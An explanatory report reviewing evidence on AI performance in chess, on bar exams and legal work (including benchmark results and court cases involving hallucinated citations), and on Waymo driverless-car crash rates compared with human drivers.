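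To test models on positions they had not seen in training, the research organisation Epoch AI used a program to generate 100 new ones, each with one best move. When Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) came out in December, every leading model had solved fewer than 40% of them. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, which were harder than average for the models. The best two, with ratings of 2400 and 2035, got 75%, and a player rated 1700 got 47%.

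Liu and colleagues tested the effect of training more cleanly by keeping the same network and changing only what it learned. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on discussions of chess and on games from their own contest, then had it practise choosing moves while Stockfish scored them. Its rating rose from 1335 to 1776, and its share of legal moves when it wasn't given a list of them rose from 9.8% to 87.6%. Chess training can therefore produce a large jump, although this doesn't show that it produced the jumps in OpenAI's models.

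In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to play chess. It had 270 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, and learned from 10 million games that Stockfish had labelled with the chance of winning after each possible move. To play, it estimated that chance for every legal move and chose the move with the highest, without considering the opponent's possible replies. Ruoss and colleagues reported a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people. Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)* gives a rating of 2299 for what appears to be the same network in a tournament between programs.

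The network played without search, but it had learned to approximate labels that Stockfish produced through an enormous amount of searching. It also received the complete position every time, and ordinary software supplied the legal moves.

Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the view in *ChessBench* that the models' weakness is architectural, because it shows that a transformer can judge chess positions very well if it trains on the right material. Keeping track of a board through a long conversation is a separate task, and o3's score of 86.9% in blindfold positions suggests that a transformer can do it, though imperfectly.

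Language models also play much better with more time to think. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has a rating of 328 at its minimal effort setting, 649 at low and 1866 at medium, with the same training and architecture in all three cases. With more text to work in, the model can try out moves and check where the pieces are, like a slow and unreliable version of an engine's search.

### What if the model uses an engine?

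For anyone who wants good chess advice, it makes sense to have the language model call a chess engine such as Stockfish. The combined system would be superhuman even if the model played badly on its own, as long as the model passed on the position and copied the answer correctly.

If a language model used Stockfish, its rating would measure the two together, and nearly all the chess skill would be Stockfish's. Under Burnell and colleagues' rule, people should get the same tools as the model. A beginner with Stockfish would also play at a superhuman level, and a match between the beginner and the model would mostly test which of them copies moves more carefully.

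A model might instead write its own chess engine. That would be a real programming achievement that most grandmasters couldn't match, but the methods are well known, and the finished engine would be a narrow system that could play without the model. The engine's rating shouldn't be credited to the model, just as Deep Blue's play didn't earn its programmers a grandmaster title.

Smaller kinds of help are harder to classify. A list of legal moves, or a second chance after an illegal move, does part of the work that a human player does alone. Kolasani and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to turn the suggestions of stronger models, which followed instructions less reliably, into valid replies. These pairs won more games than the stronger models had won alone.

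Chess Arena, an open server unconnected to Liu and colleagues' test, deals with this by rating each combination of model, settings and surrounding software separately. Its results aren't useful yet because no model has played more than six games. To guard against hidden chess engines, it suspends accounts that match an engine's moves too closely and never attempt an illegal move.

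## How well does AI do on the bar exam?

Language models can pass the US bar exam, and GPT-4 did so by a clear margin in 2023. Its performance is harder to compare with people's, because it did much better on multiple-choice questions than on essays and because the best-known comparison used an unusually weak group of candidates. Models from 2025 and 2026 answer far more multiple-choice questions correctly, but there is less good evidence about their written answers.

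### The Uniform Bar Examination

Each American state licenses its own lawyers, but many use a shared test, the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces. It takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts. In the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours. In the Multistate Essay Examination (MEE), they answer six essay questions in three hours. The Multistate Performance Test (MPT) consists of two 90-minute tasks, such as drafting a legal memo from a file of facts and a small library of sources. The sources may contradict real law, so candidates have to rely on them instead of what they already know.

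The MBE is worth 200 points, the essays 120 and the performance test 80, for a total of 400. Graders usually mark written answers out of six. Examiners then rescale the written marks to give them the same average and spread as the MBE scores:

scaled written score = M + S · (w − m) / s,

where w is the candidate's written mark, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of everyone's written marks, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the MBE scores. A written score therefore depends on how well the other candidates wrote.

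When GPT-4 came out, pass marks ranged from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona, and 270 was the most common. No part has a minimum score, so a high MBE score can make up for weak essays. About one in five candidates fails on the first attempt.

The NextGen exam has begun to replace the older bar exam. Ten jurisdictions, including Connecticut, Maryland and Oregon, gave it for the first time in July 2026, and 2,640 people completed it, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). The older format is still far more common. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that 44,472 people took the MBE that month, and NCBE plans to give the old exam until February 2028.

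NextGen also covers skills such as advising clients and negotiating. Its scores run from 500 to 750, and NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* warns against comparing them with UBE scores, so GPT-4's result has no NextGen equivalent. Candidates get one overall score with no breakdown by section, according to The Bar Examiner, NCBE's magazine. An AI's official NextGen score would not show whether it did better on multiple-choice questions than on writing. The AI results below come from the older exam, law school exams and from other countries.

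### GPT-4's score of 297

In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, answered at best 50.3% of questions correctly on a practice Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. Random guessing would average 25%. They expected a language model to pass this part soon, and GPT-4 passed it three months later.

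In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. The multiple-choice part (the MBE) was a full-length practice test made up of past official questions, and the written questions came from the real July 2022 exam. For the multiple-choice questions, they told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. They averaged its results over 18 runs with different prompts and settings.

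Researchers gave GPT-4 the written parts of the exam one sub-question at a time, because this produced more detailed answers. Two of them, a law professor and an attorney, then graded the answers together, using sample answers from successful candidates as a guide. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance test. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance test.

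| Part | Maximum | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays (MEE) | 120 | 84 | 60 |
| Performance test (MPT) | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the MBE questions correctly, compared with an average of 68% for students on NCBE's practice platform. It did best in contracts, at 88.1%, but scored below the students in constitutional law and torts. On about 15% of the torts questions it ranked the correct answer last of the four. Its weakest written answers contained legal errors, such as miscalculating the distribution of an invalid trust's assets and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that is notoriously hard for law students too.

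### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298, with the extra point on the MBE. OpenAI cited no source for its 90th-percentile claim, and NCBE doesn't publish percentiles for the UBE. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure probably came from charts from Illinois, which gave its own similar exam until 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

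February candidates are a weak comparison group because most of them have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance test |
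|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. Repeaters also make up about 23% of July candidates nationally, so Martínez estimated how first-time candidates do. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 287.6, and worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35.5. GPT-4's score is therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35.5 ≈ 0.29 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than about 62% of first-time candidates.

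To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of first-time candidates. GPT-4 outscored 62% of all first-time candidates, so it outscored 31 of the remaining 69 percent, or about 45% of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, and summaries such as Mollick's essay repeat that figure, but his tables and results section give the 45th.

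The 15th percentile estimate for GPT-4's score on the written half is probably too low. Martínez got it by removing everyone with a written score below 135, as though they had all failed. But some of them passed because they did well on the MBE, and GPT-4's written score is higher than theirs.

First-time candidates are the fairest group for judging exam performance, since including repeaters counts people again after they fail. Those who passed better represent new lawyers. Neither group has much reason to aim for a very high score, because states require only a pass, so the percentiles may somewhat overstate the model's ability relative to theirs.

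### How reliable are the essay grades?

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost exactly the same result, 75.6%, but he could not confirm the written score in the same way. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed guide for each question and first mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues used no formal rubric and knew which answers came from the model, though they also sent blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave grades as high or higher.

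The conversion from grades to points is also rough. A grade of 4.2 out of 6 is 70% of the maximum, and the scores of 84 and 56 in the table are exactly 70% of 120 and 80, whereas official scaling would have used the marks of everyone who sat the same exam. By the same proportion, a grade of 4, which most states consider a pass, is worth 133 of the 200 written points. That is about half of a typical overall pass mark, so the method is reasonable for deciding whether GPT-4 passed.

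GPT-4's pass is therefore secure, because with 158 points on the MBE it needed only 112 from its written work to reach 270, or an average grade of about 3.4. Its percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors. Martínez calculates that a written score 9 points lower would drop its written work from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

### Had GPT-4 seen the questions?

OpenAI checked for contamination by taking three random pieces of text from each question and searching for them in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* puts the share of contaminated bar questions at 0%. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a blog post, objects that such a search can miss a question that appears only in part. The search could also miss a paraphrase, and outsiders can't repeat it without access to the training data.

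GPT-4 was more likely to have seen the multiple-choice questions in training, because they came from past exams and had been on sale since 2021. The written questions dated from July 2022, after most of its training data had been collected. Earlier exposure could explain some of the gap between its multiple-choice and written results, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

Having test questions in its training data doesn't always raise a model's score. OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 39% of the questions on the LSAT, the law school admission test. When it excluded those questions, the estimated score of the text-only version of GPT-4 rose from 161 to 167.

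### Newer models on multiple-choice questions

In March 2026, Guinness World Records' *Highest AI score in the US Bar Exam* still listed GPT-4's 298 as the record, along with the claim that it beat 90% of human candidates. Newer models would almost certainly score higher. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), by the legal software company Descrybe, reports results for ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on a 200-question NCBE practice exam, apparently the one Katz and colleagues used. Each model missed between 13 and 23 questions, for scores of 88.5% to 93.5%.

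Martínez's experiments with prompts allow a rough conversion from percentage correct to scaled score. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the questions right with a bare prompt, for a scaled score of about 150, and 79.5% with worked examples in the prompt, for about 164. If the relationship is linear, 88.5% correct would scale to about 179, or around the 97th percentile of first-time candidates.

The three models tended to miss different questions. Two or more of them missed the same question only 11 times, so a majority vote would have got 189 of the 200 right, two more than the best model alone. Descrybe's own product answered all 200 correctly. That result needs independent confirmation on new questions, since the company was testing something it sells on an exam that anyone could buy. The general-purpose models may also have been helped by seeing the questions in training.

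Results from other countries are similarly high. India PR Distribution's press release for an Indian legal AI product, *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE*, reports that GPT-5.5 got 92 of 95 questions right on the All India Bar Examination and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.

Japan's bar exam sets minimum scores for individual subjects, so a high total does not guarantee a pass. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a fairly small model that its developers specialised for Japanese law. In four runs on the 2025 multiple-choice paper, it scored between 98 and 113, well above the pass mark of 81. But two of those runs would have failed because their constitutional law scores, 18 and 19 out of 50, were below the minimum. When the developers combined four runs by voting, the system scored 120 and met every minimum. Successful human candidates averaged 110.6, according to reports from exam preparation schools.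 The UBE has no subject minimums, so a candidate with uneven scores across subjects has a better chance of passing it.

### Newer models on written answers

The best recent evidence on written work in the US comes from law school finals. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that in 2025, University of Maryland professors graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it grades from A+ to B. In an earlier law school study that Martínez cites, GPT-4's grades ranged from B to C−. The Maryland researchers repeated their test with GPT-5.5 in 2026, and it did not do noticeably better than o3.

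Law school exams may be harder for models than bar essays. Barros and co-authors note in the Stetson Business Law Review that GPT-4 did very poorly on some law school exams. They attribute its relative success on the UBE more to the structure of bar exam questions than to its legal ability.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the passing threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, which admits roughly the top third of candidates. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came close to the average score of those admitted. The exam for judges and prosecutors uses the same questions but weights the subjects differently, and no model reached its threshold.

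Other language models graded the written answers in that test, so its results are less certain. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared grades from models and human examiners on essays from Thailand's bar exam. For one answer, the three human examiners gave 0, 3 and 4, while the three models gave 4, 4 and 5.5. The models gave higher grades mainly because they accepted a conclusion that the examiners considered wrong.

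In India, AI graders were often harsher than human ones. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) had both lawyers and AI models grade answers to the exam for advocates who want to file cases in the Supreme Court. On the practice and procedure paper, five human grades for Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 69 to 98, while the AI grades ranged from 63.5 to 72. Because the human grades varied so much, a difference of a few points between a model and the average candidate is weak evidence that one did better than the other.

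### Human-level or superhuman?

On the MBE, GPT-4 was human-level, and the leading models of 2026 are near the top of the human range. To show that they are superhuman, researchers would need the scores of the best candidates on the same questions. Even then, the models could not outscore those candidates by much, because the maximum is 200 correct answers.

India publishes the scores of its top candidates in several multiple-choice law exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat their average by 14.3 marks on an entrance exam for postgraduate law courses and by 19.8 on the exam for Delhi's judicial service. Those results can fairly be called superhuman, provided that the questions were not in the model's training data.

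The evidence supports rating AI as "human-level" at most on the essays. GPT-4 scored a little below the average first-time candidate. o3's law school grades suggest that later models write better answers than GPT-4 did, but good students get the same grades. GPT-4 was also human-level on the performance test, though the evidence for this is two tasks that Katz and colleagues graded themselves.

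## Does passing the bar exam predict legal work?

A language model's bar exam score is a poor guide to how well it will do legal work. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered more than 95% of the questions correctly on India's bar exam. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* gives results for the same two models on tasks that resemble a law firm's work, such as reviewing a stack of contracts and writing a report on them. GPT-5.5 met every requirement on 4.1% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 0.1%. Meeting every requirement is a strict standard, and the models' work is often more useful than those figures suggest, but the results are still much lower than the exam scores would lead one to expect.

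### What the exam samples

In the multiple-choice and essay parts of the American bar exam, candidates apply rules from memory to a short scenario that contains all the facts they need. The performance test is closer to legal practice, but its files are short and candidates don't have to find the sources.

Practising lawyers have to do several things that the older bar exam barely tests. They find their own authorities (the cases and statutes that support an argument) and check that no later court has overruled them. They question clients, who may leave out the most important facts. They read files thousands of pages long, advise on whether a claim is worth the cost of pursuing, and answer to the court and the client for their mistakes.

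For people, a pass is still some evidence of these skills. Most candidates have spent three years in law school finding and reading cases, so they know that a case is a document somebody can check. They usually notice when they are guessing, and they know that inventing a case could end their careers. Even so, a pass is only a rough guide to these skills, and law firms don't let new lawyers work alone just because they passed.

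A model may have the exam knowledge without any of these habits. It writes citations the way it writes everything else, by producing text that is likely to come next, so it can make up a case with a plausible name, court and year. Such a confident falsehood is called a *hallucination*. Bar essays rarely expose the problem, because candidates can get good marks without citing cases.

### Tests of legal research tools

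Legal publishers tried to solve this with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database of real law and gives the model the passages it finds. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues checked such claims by putting about 200 legal questions to LexisNexis's tool, two Thomson Reuters tools and, for comparison, GPT-4. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

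The legal tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). GPT-4 hallucinated more often, so retrieval helped. But LexisNexis's claim about its links could be true even when an answer is wrong, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence it follows.

Those rates describe products from 2024. *VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested three newer legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions in July 2025, shortly before GPT-5 came out. Lawyers from one US firm answered the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

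The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but scored 6 points lower on its sources. The lawyers outscored the AI products on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the answer depended on context or judgement. The lawyers and all the AI products except ChatGPT scored much lower on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction.

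Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they did better. Those margins would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but the overall scores, which are the safer guide, show a lead of only 5 to 9 points.

The scoring may also have favoured AI. The lawyers' shorter answers lost points for leaving out parts of the reference answer, though fewer of them scored zero. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing. The result supports the claim that these tools are as good as one firm's lawyers at answering self-contained research questions.

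### False citations in court

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose a motion in a personal injury claim. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court challenged them, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023.

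Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. It contained 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 for 2026.

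These numbers can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. More lawyers are using AI, and judges and opponents now look for fake cases, so the count could rise even while the tools improve. The count is also weak evidence about any particular model, because the database lists the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 lawyer entries. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but between 30 and 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. Specialised tools have therefore not ended the problem, although many of these lawyers skipped a check that would have caught the errors.

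Some of the errors are much easier to catch than others. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. In 53% of them the case did not exist, in 20% the quotation was false, and in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case. Software that looks up each case and searches it for the quotation could catch most errors of the first two kinds, which make up about three-quarters of the total. Someone has to read and understand the case to catch the third kind.

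Having AI review a legal brief is not enough to catch false citations. In a New York trademark dispute, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). He then filed more false citations while the judge was deciding how to respond to the first ones. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Most penalties are far smaller, with a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that record a sum.

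### Trials with law students

Several experiments have measured how much AI helps people do legal work, and the early ones used GPT-4. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that it improved students' results on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, then ran the first randomised trial on realistic legal tasks and graded the work blind. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and not on every task.

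Later tools helped more. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) describes a trial in which 127 law students each did six tasks, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent, a legal tool that uses retrieval. Both tools improved the students' work. Their analysis was deeper with o1-preview but contained more hallucinations. With Vincent, they made about as many false statements as they did without AI.

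In 2026 Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported a trial of newer AI tools with about 100 students. AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the students who used AI early on also did better later, after they had lost access to it. The article also covers the risks of using AI to revise a finished analysis.

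The gains in quality from using AI have grown since GPT-4. But the trials on realistic tasks compared students with and without AI, so they didn't measure how well the AI would have done alone. Choi and Schwarcz tested GPT-4 alone on law school exams, and with the best prompts it outscored both the average student and the average student using AI. Experienced lawyers might also gain less from AI than students do, since students have more to learn from a competent first draft.

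### Tests on whole pieces of work

For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations, including law. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's finished work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Across all occupations, they judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as the expert's or better 47.6% of the time. Later models have raised the top figure to about 74%.

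GDPval's public set, which the graders used for these comparisons, has only five tasks for each occupation, so a different result on one task would change a model's score for lawyers by 20 percentage points. The tasks also come with full instructions and involve no contact with a client, whereas lawyers often start a case without the full context and have to work out what they need to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working this out.

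A larger legal test comes from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. Its Legal Agent Benchmark has a private set of 120 tasks from 24 areas of practice. In each task, an *agent* (a model that uses tools to work through a job in several steps) reads a set of files and produces a document, such as a report for the team handling a takeover. Legal experts set the requirements for each task, and language models check whether the document meets them. The agent passes a task only if its document meets every requirement.

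*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), which gave Harvey's first results, reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of the tasks. By 19 November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had passed 27.08% in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). The two tests used different software and versions of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Mercor tested several generations of Claude side by side and found a similar trend, with 8.7% for Opus 4.7, 9.4% for Opus 4.8 and 17.8% for Opus 5.

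Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements, so its failures were mostly near misses. If a task had 35 requirements and the model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them about 27% of the time (0.963³⁵). A supervising lawyer could often quickly fix a draft that narrowly failed, if they knew where the error was.

Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee that the rest of the document is true. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks each document against the files and gives no credit if it contains a *material* hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. This changes the ranking a great deal:

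| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Requirements met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 3.9% | 94.8% | 3.82 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 4.2% | 90.0% | 0.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |

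GPT-6 Astra made a material error of this kind about once in 33 tasks, while Gemini 4 Argon made nearly four per task. Astra missed more of the requirements, but a law firm might still reasonably prefer it because a missing section is often easier to notice than a false sentence.

The low pass rates show that the models' documents need checking, but they don't establish that the models are worse than lawyers, because none of these leaderboards includes a score for lawyers. A busy junior lawyer's first draft would also fail some of the requirements, perhaps on most tasks.

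### Missing tools or the wrong test?

One explanation for the gap between exam results and legal work is that the models lacked tools and checks. If so, they should fail less often as developers add them. The evidence on citations fits this explanation well. Retrieval reduced hallucinations as early as 2024, and Astra's low rate shows that a current model can mostly stick to the documents it is given. Grupen and colleagues also found that agents that checked and then revised their drafts passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, a large difference given that the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. This is a correlation, though, and better models may simply have been more likely to check their work.

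The other explanation, that the exam never measured the job, better fits the failures on long files. The agents in Harvey's tests had the documents and the tools to read them, but still missed requirements that a careful reader who knew the law would be expected to meet. An exam with short, complete fact patterns doesn't test that kind of thoroughness. There is little evidence for either explanation when it comes to questioning and advising clients, because the benchmarks don't include clients.

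The second explanation is right about the exam. Even if a future model passes all of Harvey's tasks, its bar exam score will not have been the reason to expect that success. The first explanation is probably right that many of the failures are temporary, and models improved so quickly during 2026 that any specific pass rate may soon be out of date.

For drafting, the evidence supports using AI with a lawyer's review, though the review uses up much of the time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts across all occupations took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempt about 90 times faster than the expert, and experts preferred it to the human version 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average time is

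4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because an expert can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again. A better model would also save more.

AI can give a useful first answer to a legal research question and a list of cases to read. In Vals AI's test, it did this at least as well as lawyers working without AI. A lawyer still has to read each case and confirm that it supports the argument.

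The evidence doesn't support letting a model practise law unsupervised. Even the most successful agent missed at least one requirement on nearly three-quarters of Harvey's tasks, and those tasks didn't involve dealing with a client. A court also can't fine a model or suspend it from practice. In the federal courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, and in the trademark case the client lost as well.

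## Do driverless cars crash less than people?

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several US cities, crash much less often on city streets than the average human driver. The evidence is strong for crashes that injure someone, but there is too little to tell whether the cars are involved in fewer deaths. Other companies publish too little data to calculate a comparable crash rate.

### How to make the comparison fair

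Comparing the official crash counts for driverless cars and human drivers directly would make driverless cars look far worse than they are. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this covered almost any physical contact. Crashes involving only human drivers usually enter the statistics only if someone tells the police. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries.

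Researchers can correct for this by removing from the driverless count any crash that a person wouldn't have reported, as IIHS does, or by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count, as Waymo does for injury crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, police records contain only 68%, so a recorded human rate of 1.33 per million miles becomes 1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96.

Another approach is to compare only crashes too serious for most people to hide, such as those that set off an airbag. But some signs of severity, such as towing, mean different things for the two kinds of car. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every US operator, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. The automated car is usually standing still when the two collide, so damage alone wouldn't produce that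 pattern. Companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock.

The human figures also have to come from the same places and types of road, because crash rates are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones. They have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The right comparison is 3.3, since using 1.9 would make a fleet that crashed as often as people look nearly twice as bad.

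### The insurers' study

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, which insurers fund. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. These covered 977 separate incidents, because companies had often filed several reports on one crash. The team excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also excluded two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

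They then read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the crashes where this didn't happen. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car.

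Waymo's cars had driven 49.96 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 64 / 49.96 = 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas, with freeways left out, had about 901,500 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The reduction is therefore

(4.06 − 1.28) / 4.06 ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75% fewer.

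| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

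Waymo had only two crashes in Austin, too few to show that the city is an exception. An average human driver would have had 1.9 over the same distance, and Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 88% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and by its own figures, its injury crash rate in the city is 84% below the human rate.

More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where people crash most often, but this hardly affects the overall result. At each area's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67% fewer.

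The judgement about which crashes people would report matters more. Counting only the 25 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues were sure people would report would raise the reduction to 88%. They consider their method conservative, partly because the police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they labelled "yes" and 42% of those they labelled "maybe". But the police were also involved in 16% of the 577 crashes they rejected, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, slightly more than the 159 crashes they kept. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would lower the reduction to about 64%. For the reduction to disappear, people would have to report 203 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes in the sample, more than three times as many as Teoh and colleagues judged possible.

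### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. It gives the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, from which one can recover the counts:

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
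| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |

The counts include every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with a moving or stopped Waymo, regardless of who was at fault. They exclude crashes in which the Waymo was legally parked. Injuries to anyone inside or outside the car are counted.

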